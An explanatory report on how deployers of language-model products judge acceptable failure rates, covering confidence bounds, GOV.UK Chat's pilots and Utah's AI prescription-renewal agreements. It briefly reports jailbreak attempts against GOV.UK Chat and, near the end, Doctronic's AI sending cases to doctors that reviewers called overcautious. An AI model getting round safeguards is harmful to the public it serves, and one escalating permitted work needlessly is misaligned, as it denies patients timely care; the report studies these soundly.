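# How Deployers Decide What Failure Rate Is Acceptable in Language Model Products

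## What a residual failure rate is and who bears its cost

A language model is a program that generates text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies and public bodies build products on these models, such as chatbots that answer customers, tools that write up a doctor's consultation, and agents that carry out office tasks on their own. All of these products make some errors, which testing, filters and human review reduce. The residual failure rate is the share of a product's outputs or tasks that still fail after all safeguards are in place.

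The deployer, the organisation that puts the product into use with customers, staff or the public, usually has to decide whether that share is small enough. The vendor (the company that supplies the model, or a product built on it) may have already shaped the choice through its contract. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, prescribes no level of risk that an organisation should tolerate, but it warns that trying to remove risk entirely can backfire, because no organisation can eliminate every failure.

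### Why some failures remain

The best-known failure is hallucination, output that states something false or unsupported by the source as if it were true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial theory of why it persists. The paper compares generating valid statements with classifying statements as valid or invalid. Generating them is in a sense harder, because any model that generates text can also classify statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The paper proves that a model's rate of generated errors is at least about twice its rate of classification errors, minus two correction terms that are small in the cases of interest.

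A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, because the data contain no pattern that links them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model, which is what the first stage of training produces, should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if the data contain no mistakes. Later training removes many errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that others survive because most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

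None of this proves that a finished product must fail at a particular rate, because the product can look birthdays up or decline to answer. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but nobody would pay for it. The residual rate is therefore partly a choice about how much the product should attempt. Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. One OpenAI model declined 52% of the time on a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, and another declined 1% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a web page on the same research.

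### Failures, units and inputs

A failure rate such as "2%" is meaningless until someone specifies what counts as a failure, what unit is being counted, and what mix of inputs the product received.

The definition of failure alone can change a model's measured failure rate severalfold. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 risky prompts 100 times each on several models. GPT-OSS-20B failed 1.3% of the time if only harmful output counted, 1.7% if answering a request it should have refused also counted, and 7.8% if gibberish counted too. For Gemma 3N E4B, the same three definitions gave 5.4%, 19.5% and 19.5%. Gemma's failure rate was therefore about four times GPT-OSS-20B's under the first definition, eleven times under the second, and two and a half times under the third.

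Declined answers also make failure rates easy to misread. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for factual questions, which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, whether wrong, partial or declined. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the firm's list, 4%, which is the share of its responses other than correct ones that were wrong, not the share of all its answers. An older model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 54% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, so it gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, the article that reported these two figures, incorrectly described the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. That is impossible, because the shares of right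 and wrong answers would then add up to 142%.

The unit used to count failures matters as much. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of the individual claims made by the model o3 were false, while 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major false claim. At nearly nine claims per response, independent errors would have put at least one false claim in about 70% of responses, so presumably the errors were clustered and many were not major. Longer answers can also offset an improvement in the accuracy of individual claims. *GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, yet its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each. The failure rate is higher again when counted by customer. Someone who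 asks 50 questions, each with an independent 1% chance of a wrong answer, has about a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

Testers often pick hard inputs on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures factual errors on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by earlier models, and warns that error rates there should be much higher than in ordinary use. Some published rates also leave out the effect of safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the safety report on an earlier model, estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs comply with the company's harassment policy. That leaves about 470 violations per million outputs before the other protections are applied, so the residual rate of a product built on the model should be lower.

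### What a rate costs

Two products with the same failure rate can do very different amounts of harm. NIST treats risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences are. Broadwater supplies the probability half as a simple count: expected failures equal the number of queries times the failure rate. To bring in the consequences, a deployer can sort failures into severity classes, grades that reflect the harm a failure could cause, such as minor or major, and give each class its own rate and cost. Then:

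expected loss = number of uses × sum over severity classes of (rate × cost per failure)

Take an invented product that gives one million answers a month.

| Severity class | Rate | Failures a month | Cost of each | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2% | 20,000 | $0.10 | $2,000 |
| Serious | 0.01% | 100 | $500 | $50,000 |

Serious errors make up about one in 200 failures but cause 96% of the loss. A team that eliminated every minor error would cut its overall failure rate from 2.01% to 0.01% and save $2,000 a month. Halving the serious errors would barely change the overall rate but would save $25,000 a month.

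The formula relies on guessed costs, and its average doesn't show whether losses arrive separately or together. Broadwater calls the count a first-order approximation that assumes independent failures. Language models can easily break that assumption, because a wrong answer to a popular question may go to everyone who asks it. *Un-Insurable Generative AI Harms* (Selby, 2024), a consultancy white paper, grades AI harms for insurers partly by the extent to which claims arrive together. The grades range from a random wrong answer to a single user, which an insurer can easily absorb, to an attack on a developer that switches off the safeguards for all of its customers at once, which Selby rates as catastrophic for insurers.

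The deployer's expected loss also depends on who pays for the errors. If customers pay for the $500 errors, the deployer's expected loss is $2,000 a month, and it has little financial reason to fix anything except the minor errors.

### What a clean test run supports

Serious failures can dominate the loss while being rare enough for testers to miss. Suppose a team runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, each test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence the team can rule out any p that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest rate it cannot rule out solves

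(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*CPUNeSy* (2026), a paper on making models reason more reliably, applies this expression to a run of 233 tests without an error and gets 1.28%. A simpler approximation, called the rule of three, is p ≈ 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3. By this rule, 300 tests without an error support a claim of "below 1%", and "below 0.01%" needs about 30,000.

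The value 3/n is a confidence bound, the highest (or, for other questions, the lowest) true rate compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level. After 300 clean tests of the invented product, a serious-error rate of almost 1% remains possible, which would mean nearly 10,000 serious errors a month and a loss of close to $5 million. To rule out a rate above the assumed 0.01%, the team needs 30,000 tests without a failure, which would take 2,500 hours of expert checking at five minutes per test. A single failure among them raises the bound to about 0.016%, and the team has to run more tests.

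A deployer that judges systems by a confidence bound will reject some whose measured score meets the target. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a procedure for qualifying AI agents for business use, in which a system passes only if the lower 95% bound on its reliability meets the target. In one trial with a 76% target, a system with a point estimate of 76.2% failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) classifies a promised error rate as kept if the whole 95% interval is at or below the promised rate, broken if the whole interval is above it, and undetermined otherwise.

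Inconclusive results matter once money depends on a threshold, the measured value at which a product may be released or must be withdrawn, or a payment is due. The contract then needs a rule for handling them, and any such rule favours one side.

All of this assumes independent tests on a representative sample. Broadwater's 9,000 outputs per model measure failure rates on the 90 tested prompts quite precisely, but the rates on new prompts remain fairly uncertain. Someone must also judge each output, often without an answer key. One substitute is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a human expert who reviews the system's decision agrees with it, though any mistakes the expert makes carry over into the rate.

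### Why live use may differ

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives two reasons why tests miss failures that users later encounter. Live queries may differ in kind from test queries, and there are far more of them, often by orders of magnitude, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still appear soon after release. A third possible reason is that testers examined a different configuration from the one people use. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, urges auditors to test the configuration that developers can deploy, not only the one used for the published benchmarks.

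Even when a test is well matched, the bound it gives before release covers only the system as it was at the time. Performance can later change because the system's inputs, its task or the model have changed, which is called drift. Customers start asking about a new tariff, staff begin using a meeting summariser for legal letters, or the vendor swaps the model behind an unchanged product name. NIST's *Manage*, the part of its playbook on responding to risk, recommends regular monitoring for this reason. Where the stakes are high, the deployer may have to include its test results in an assurance case, a structured, documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

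### Who carries the loss

Once an organisation has an estimate, it has four options, which NIST and Selby both list. It can avoid the risk by dropping the product or blocking the questions on which serious errors occur, reduce it with controls such as human review, transfer it to someone else through a contract or an insurance policy, or accept it. It can also combine these options, but each has a limit. In the *READY or Not* trial, Gemini-3.1-Pro met the target only when the procedure sent every case to a human, which left nothing automated. Transferring the risk changes who pays for failures but does not by itself prevent them.

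The loss can end up with the user, the deployer, the vendor or an insurer. It often starts with the user: a customer who acted on a wrong answer is out of pocket until a court, a contract or the deployer's goodwill shifts the cost. These are the instruments that shift it, and the terms that limit them:

- A warranty is a contractual promise that a product will have a stated quality.
- An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's specified losses or legal claims.
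- A liability cap is the most that one party to a contract can have to pay the other.
- A performance guarantee is a promise to pay compensation if a measured quantity, such as accuracy, misses an agreed value.
- Silent cover is insurance that may pay for AI losses only because the policy does not mention AI.
- Affirmative cover is insurance whose wording expressly includes AI losses.
- An exclusion is policy wording that removes a kind of loss from cover.

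A liability cap can limit an indemnity. Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical product indemnifies the deployer for serious errors, but the indemnity is capped at $100,000 a year. If those errors cost $50,000 a month, the deployer reaches the cap after two months and bears the cost of serious errors for the rest of the year.

### Four questions for any deployment

Teams that evaluate these products make several decisions that are easy to run together. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, an interview study of 19 practitioners, separate what a team assesses, how it measures that, and what score it will accept, and they point out that setting the acceptable score embeds values. Once money is involved, there are four things to ask of any deployment:

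1. What counts as a failure? The answer has to cover the unit, the inputs and whether declining to answer counts.
2. Who sets the number? It may be a product team, a regulator, a vendor's lawyers or an underwriter, and they do not bear the same costs.
3. What evidence supports it? A clean run of 300 tests and a clean run of 30,000 support very different promises.
4. Who pays on each side of it? A product that stays within its accepted rate still fails, a hundred times a month in the serious class of the invented example, and the party that pays for those failures need not be the one that pays once the rate goes over.

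## How product teams and GOV.UK Chat judged what was good enough

Most direct evidence on how deployers choose an acceptable failure rate comes from interviews and surveys of people who build the products. They describe a lot of testing, but few describe deciding in advance what score would stop a release. GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot, is a useful check on these accounts because its deployer published enough for outsiders to follow the decision from first experiment to public launch.

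### What practitioners say about pass marks

Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, who mostly build on models that other companies supply. Their products include a system that writes up clinical conversations, a legal research tool and voice assistants for cars. The researchers use "criterion" to mean the score a team will accept, such as an F1 score above 0.95. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a system scores high only if it finds most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms. A team can choose sensible qualities to assess and measure them carefully without setting a criterion.

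The interviews turned up ten evaluation practices:

| Practice | Practitioners (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Feedback from users | 17 |
| Continuing review by domain experts | 15 |
| Automated tests | 13 |
| Turning broad qualities into things a team can test | 14 |
| Choosing practical metrics | 14 |
| Turning ad hoc checks into reusable tools | 11 |
| Workshops to agree on what to evaluate | 13 |
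| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
| Persuading colleagues that evaluation matters | 10 |

A vibe check means trying the product and judging the output by feel, though it can be done systematically. One designer of a creative writing assistant kept a huge spreadsheet and marked each prompt out of ten, but she said the marks still came down to vibes. Teams also run automated tests, which are more formal, but one engineer called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his product.

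Setting a pass mark is not among the ten. The paper doesn't count how many teams had one, but several of the people it quotes did not. One was unsure whether a score of 40% was good or bad. Another worked on case management software at a large company, where her colleagues had chosen to measure groundedness, the extent to which answers stick to the documents the system retrieved, because it was the option they objected to least. She asked them what they would do if the product scored 0.5, and the best answer she got was that they would monitor for trends. When she asked whether they would pull the product over bad scores, nobody replied. A third practitioner described evaluators reporting problems late in development and colleagues going live anyway.

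That third practitioner also described something close to a stopping rule, although it included no acceptable failure rate. He lists the things that must not happen, turns each into a requirement, and ties every test to a requirement. A failed test then shows which requirement the product has broken, so failures are sorted by type before anyone counts them.

Even with evaluation data, 17 of the 19 couldn't work out what to change, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. A low score may come from the prompt, the retrieval step, the model, its settings or some combination of them. One team accepted a tester's complaint that its chatbot was patronising, but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the tone, the persona or the length of the replies. If a score is too low and a team doesn't know how to raise it, the team can do little except release the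 product anyway or shelve it. This may be why the question about pulling the product met with silence.

The paper argues that each project now negotiates what counts as success instead of using a fixed threshold, and that this is a reasonable adaptation to products whose users disagree about what a good answer is. The argument has some merit for a writing assistant, but it is less reassuring for clinical notes, where, as one engineer in the study pointed out, a single wrong word can negate the whole report. A team that negotiates its standard after seeing the results can also nearly always settle on one that its product meets.

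These are self-reports from people recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, who were probably more interested in evaluation than most. If so, the sample understates how many teams do very little evaluation.

The uncertainty is not new. At Microsoft, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people and received 332 survey responses, of which 182 covered work on language models. One manager, asking how to tell whether a feature was doing well, put it as "What's the bar". Another interviewee complained that engineers treated a benchmark like a conventional software test, in which everything has to pass, when 63 failures simply showed him the limits of the system. In the survey, 46.5% agreed that teams chose their metrics ad hoc, and 76.6% reported manual effort in testing. (Van der Maden and colleagues cite the second figure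 as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, which is a different quantity.)

Every team that Nahar and colleagues interviewed released in stages, first inside the company and then to wider groups, and watched for problems throughout. This limits how many people encounter failures while the team is learning how often they occur. Staged release doesn't determine how many failures are too many unless someone sets a number for each stage, as in Utah's prescription pilot. Fewer than 3% of the 12,878 people the researchers emailed replied, and all of them worked for one company with unusually good tools.

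### What the larger surveys count

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of deployed systems. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey with 306 responses, of which 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, which allowed more than one choice. Of these, 74% (about 23) had people check the outputs, 52% used another language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules.

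The main text reports that 15 of the 20 interviewed teams worked without a benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. Without a stable test set, there is no agreed set of cases for measuring a threshold like "at least 95% correct". The main text gives no figure for teams with a fixed pass mark.

Many of these teams limited the damage a failure could cause. In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about half served mainly the company's own employees, who can catch errors more easily than customers can. Some interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could suggest a repair to a computer system but an engineer had to carry it out. These measures reduce expected loss mostly by limiting the harm from each failure rather than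 by lowering the model's own error rate.

Some of the teams that used a model as a judge had a numerical cut-off for sending responses to experts. The judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed those below the cut-off and a random sample of the rest. The cut-off did not determine whether the product was good enough to release.

*AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from companies' real tasks, includes a smaller survey that comes closer to counting teams with no standard at all. It covered 27 AI product companies from a single startup accelerator in December 2025 and January 2026. Seven of them (25.9%) had no explicit evaluation criteria, and at 70.4% of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task. We can't assume that all the other companies had thresholds, because an explicit criterion need not be a number.

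How much error is tolerable also depends on the task. *AlphaEval* scores its core procurement tasks as pass or fail and allows no numerical errors in clinical trial forms, but it gives partial credit on finance and research tasks.

These surveys don't show what share of deployers use fixed thresholds. Human review is common among the teams that answered, and a noticeable minority of young companies lack explicit standards. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

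### A team that did set numbers

Fixed pass marks do exist. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes an internal marketing assistant that had to clear five of them before each release:

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | at least 80% |
| Context kept across a research conversation | at least 90% |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% |
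| Answers needing a source that cite one | at least 80% |
| Response time, 95th percentile | under 15 seconds |

The gate let a version go ahead if it met all five targets, held it for human review if it narrowly missed any of them, and automatically rejected it if it fell below 70% of any target. Over 38 test runs, the gate rejected two versions, both because too few answers cited a source.

Maiorano based the thresholds largely on the system's past performance. Earlier versions had completed 92–95% of tasks, so Maiorano set the pass mark 12 to 15 points lower, which left room for harder tests without constant false alarms. The pass mark for citing sources was also below the 88–95% that earlier versions had scored. A threshold chosen this way is good for catching a version that has become much worse, but it doesn't show whether the usual version was good enough, because the calculation doesn't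 include how much harm an error does.

The safety mark is the oddest of the five. Maiorano describes 95% as near-zero tolerance, yet it lets one safety test in 20 fail. Automatic rejection starts below 66.5%, so a version that passed 70% of the safety tests would go to a person for review. That may be defensible for an unreleased tool, but the same five marks would have very different implications if the public were using it. This is also one developer's account of one product.

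### Errors people tolerate from humans and from machines

A deployer could also base its threshold on the error rate of the people who do the job now, but people may hold a machine to a stricter standard. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, report a small poll on this from a Copenhagen hospital, where an AI system for reading knee X-rays had misclassified its first patient. The team had spent almost a year planning to introduce the system, but realised only after this error that it had no acceptable error rate in mind.

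At a morning conference in February 2022, the team asked radiology staff what error rate they would accept from human readers reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then what rate they would accept from an AI model. The answers averaged 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. The 44 respondents included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists and radiographers, and their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points on each question. The researchers left out a 45th person, who would have accepted 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% and 8.4% and shrink the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3.

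The same AI had made errors in 13% of cases in an earlier validation study, and human readers had made errors in 10–14% when researchers compared them with experts. The AI's error rate was nearly twice the average that staff said they would accept from AI, while the human rate was roughly at the average they would accept from people.

The poll is weak evidence for any general rule. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have anchored their second answer. The poll concerned software that classifies images, whose errors are much easier to define than a chatbot's. It also recorded only what people said they would accept, in a department where a specialist later read every X-ray, so nobody had to accept those rates in practice. The poll does show that "as good as a person" may not satisfy the people who work alongside a system, and that a deployer who adopts that standard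 will have to defend that choice.

### GOV.UK Chat: the version the government held back

GOV.UK is the UK government's website for public guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs it, built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. The chatbot searches GOV.UK for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them.

GDS tested GOV.UK Chat in five phases. The first three stayed inside government, the fourth involved a dozen users, and the fifth invited 1,000. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the responses useful, and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts separately assessed a sample of answers for accuracy and completeness. On that evidence, GDS concluded that the answers fell short of the "highest level of accuracy"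 needed for a site like GOV.UK, and it kept working on the chatbot. The post doesn't give the chatbot's score or the score it would have needed.

The testers saw a few hallucinations, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. They also found that some users played down the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some believed answers from GOV.UK could not be wrong, that any mistake would be the fault of their own question, or that they would be able to spot it. This makes a given error rate more harmful for GDS than for an unknown startup, because users who trust an answer have less reason to check it. GDS responded by explaining hallucination to new users before they asked anything.

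### What the two public pilots measured

A larger pilot began in November 2024 on selected GOV.UK pages for businesses. Tax specialists at HMRC, the UK's tax authority, scored the answers, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) compared them with reference answers written by its own content designers. GDS acknowledged in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that no one in the industry had reached 100% accuracy, and that managing the remaining errors was part of using the technology. By then, GDS was looking for an acceptable error rate above zero.

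The next pilot took place in the GOV.UK phone app in October 2025. Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an official transparency record that takes its title from the parent department, capped it at 2,000 users and four weeks. The pilots differed a good deal in scale and in what they examined:

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
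| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 question-and-answer pairs | answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |
| Other work | 99 usability tests, 15 user diaries | speed tests with 144 people, 12 observed sessions |

By the time of the app pilot, GDS had changed most of the system. It had moved from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and then to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The 2023 version had handled GOV.UK content a page at a time and sometimes failed on long pages, so GDS now split pages into sections by their headings. The website pilot had shown that the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because of how users phrased their questions, so GDS made it ask for clarification. One set of filters blocked unsuitable questions, and another checked each answer before the user saw it.

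Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) sets out the rule that guided these changes. Each new version was supposed to improve on at least one of six criteria without getting worse on any other. The criteria were groundedness, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability, and "reputational safety", which meant avoiding inappropriate or inaccurate output. Like Maiorano's gate, the rule compares the system with its earlier versions. It can show that the chatbot is improving, but someone still has to decide when it is good enough.

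GDS gave up some speed, which was not among the six, to use newer, more accurate models. The average answer took 10.7 seconds. GDS judged this acceptable to users, although they were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers.

### What 90% accuracy covers

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports accuracy of 76% in the earliest benchmark and 90% across all topics in the latest figure. It doesn't specify which version scored 76% or which sample of answers produced the 90%.

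Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the 10% that fail answer only part of the question, while others are false. GDS does not publish a breakdown by severity, so an answer that leaves out one of several required documents would count the same as one that gives the wrong tax deadline.

The chatbot also answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the answers it gave, then out of every 1,000 such questions, about 792 got an accurate answer, 88 got one that fell short, and 120 got none. GDS wants to raise the answer rate, but says that a partial answer or none is better than a misleading one. It has not published how many extra wrong answers it would accept to answer more of the 120.

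User satisfaction would have been a poor guide to whether the chatbot was good enough, because it did not separate the versions as expert scoring did. In the later survey, 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023. These percentages appear to be based on the app pilot's 45 responses, and the two surveys covered different groups of users, so the comparison could have missed a real change. Still, a product team that looked only at satisfaction would have had little reason to hold the chatbot back in 2023 and would have seen no sign of improvement since.

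GDS tracked attempts to trick the chatbot into giving a harmful or inappropriate response, known as jailbreaking, as a separate kind of failure. The safeguards stopped all 508 attempts in the two pilots. By the rule of three, this result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.6% for attempts of the same kind. GDS does not present it as proof of safety and calls jailbreaking a continuing risk.

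### The decision to launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS) announced in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (December 2025) that it had decided, based on the pilots, to open the chatbot to the public. In the March 2026 post with the 90% figure, GDS repeated the decision and said it felt confident enough to widen access. Neither that post nor the launch announcement in May gives a score the chatbot had to reach, though GDS may have had one internally. Publicly, GDS presented an improving trend, a set of safeguards and a comparison with other products.

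The comparison is hard to check because neither the transparency record of October 2025 nor the March post names a benchmark or gives a rival's score. The record describes the chatbot as "beating industry standards", and the post describes its accuracy as in line with industry benchmarks and better than that of popular consumer assistants on government questions. In a March reply to a parliamentary question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said effectiveness was judged through structured user testing and independent evaluation.

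GDS released the chatbot in stages, first switching it on for users of the app without publicity on 26 March 2026. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), published that day, reported the same level of performance as in the pilot, again without giving a figure. The app had 563,000 registered users at the time, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, so under 2% of them had tried the chatbot before GDS began to promote it. In March GDS had planned to start testing on the website later in 2026. The May announcement, which is the latest account of the service, says the chatbot is open to everyone who signs in to the app and a website version is still to be explored.

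This case is limited evidence about other deployers. GDS earns nothing from answering more questions, has an unusually trusted name to protect, and publishes far more than most companies would. A retailer with the same 90% accuracy might have launched two years earlier, or never. The case does show that a deployer can measure accuracy carefully, hold a product back because the accuracy is too low, and later release it without telling the public what accuracy it required.

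The remaining errors first harm the people who ask the questions. The only human review listed in the transparency record is by the user, whom GDS encourages to check the linked pages. According to the appeals entry, the tool makes no decisions and only summarises guidance. Someone who misses a payment because of an incomplete answer will find a link to the correct page underneath it, but the record does not mention compensation.

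## Prescription renewals in Utah: agreement with doctors as a condition for autonomy

Unlike GDS, the state of Utah has published a required score for one AI system, which renews prescriptions. Reviewing doctors must agree with more than 98% of the system's first 250 decisions before it can issue prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval.

Normally, only a licensed clinician can authorise a prescription renewal. A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy make agreements that suspend specific rules for a company for a limited time while the Office collects data on the company's product. The Office has made agreements with Doctronic, a startup whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions; Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions; and Nolla Health, whose AI writes new prescriptions for acne. Doctronic's agreement was the first, and it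 does not require the AI to reach a particular score.

### What Doctronic's AI may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed their contract on 23 and 24 October 2025, though it is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The service opened in January 2026. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

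The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, describes the list as excluding controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, the signed list included four drugs for which the same memo recommends laboratory tests. It recommends that patients have current results on file before the AI keeps renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, and that patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The signed list also included flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that the memo recommends removing altogether.

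A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to the pharmacy, subject to whatever review the current phase requires.

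The AI must also send a case to a doctor if it falls outside clinical guidelines, the information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. It must do the same if clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement doesn't specify. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal.

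### Three phases without a pass mark

In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every AI decision before the renewal reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, a doctor still reviews every decision, but only after the renewal has reached the pharmacy, when the patient may already have the pills. In phase three, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

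The agreement lists "benchmarks" for each phase. In phase one they are the share of requests the AI approves, the rate at which doctors agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed. None of these has a required value, so they don't serve as thresholds. Read literally, the only condition for ending phase one is reaching the 250th patient, so phase two could begin even if doctors had overruled the AI half the time.

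In practice the Office could prevent that, because either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The Utah Department of Commerce's April 2026 letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, also requires "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can start. The letter doesn't define what rate would count as consistent.

Published accounts of the phases differ from the signed agreement. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes doctors checking the first 250 renewals of each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, from August 2026, puts the 10% sampling in phase two. The state's April letter matches the signed agreement, in which a doctor reviews each phase-two renewal soon after the AI issues it. The director of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence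 Policy can amend the protocol in writing. The Office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that the parties have changed which data they collect but mentions no change to the phases.

Dinsmore's version requires 250 renewals in each of the drug list's nine classes, or 2,250 checks before the AI could act alone. The signed text requires 250 patients in total, spread over 192 drugs, which is little more than one patient per drug on average. That sample could easily include nobody on flecainide, and a good result on blood pressure tablets would reveal little about how the AI handles blood thinners.

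### What Legion Health's pass marks can establish

Legion Health's later agreement covers a narrower set of drugs, such as SSRI antidepressants, and excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. The AI must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Random monthly sampling follows.

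Legion needs more than 98% agreement across 250 cases, so it can pass with four disagreements. That is a disagreement rate of 1.6%, but the confidence-bound method from the first section, extended to runs with some failures, puts the true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 4%. The second stage requires more than 99% agreement across 1,000 cases, which allows nine disagreements. That result would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.4% to 1.7%.

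Luck plays a large part near the pass mark. A system with which doctors would disagree 2% of the time in the long run doesn't meet a standard of "above 98%", yet it has about a 44% chance of passing the first stage. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% passes about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 1% fails about one time in nine. The second stage is much harder to pass by luck, and the 2% system would pass it less than 1% of the time. But by then the AI would have issued 1,000 prescriptions, and doctors would have disputed about 20 of them.

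The state could have asked for more certainty. To have 95% confidence that the true agreement rate was above 98%, it could allow only one disagreement in 250. For a rate above 99%, it could allow four in 1,000. A good system would fail this stricter test more often, and the company would have to pay for more reviews. Legion's pass marks are a reasonable way to screen out poor systems, but passing them does not establish that the true rate is above 98% or 99%.

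The state's summary also doesn't define disagreement. It could mean that a doctor refused a renewal, asked for one more blood test, or thought the AI should have approved a case it escalated. The first five months of Doctronic's pilot show how much the definition matters.

### Five months of renewals

The Office published results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and called the other 31% overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

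| AI's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Send to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 |

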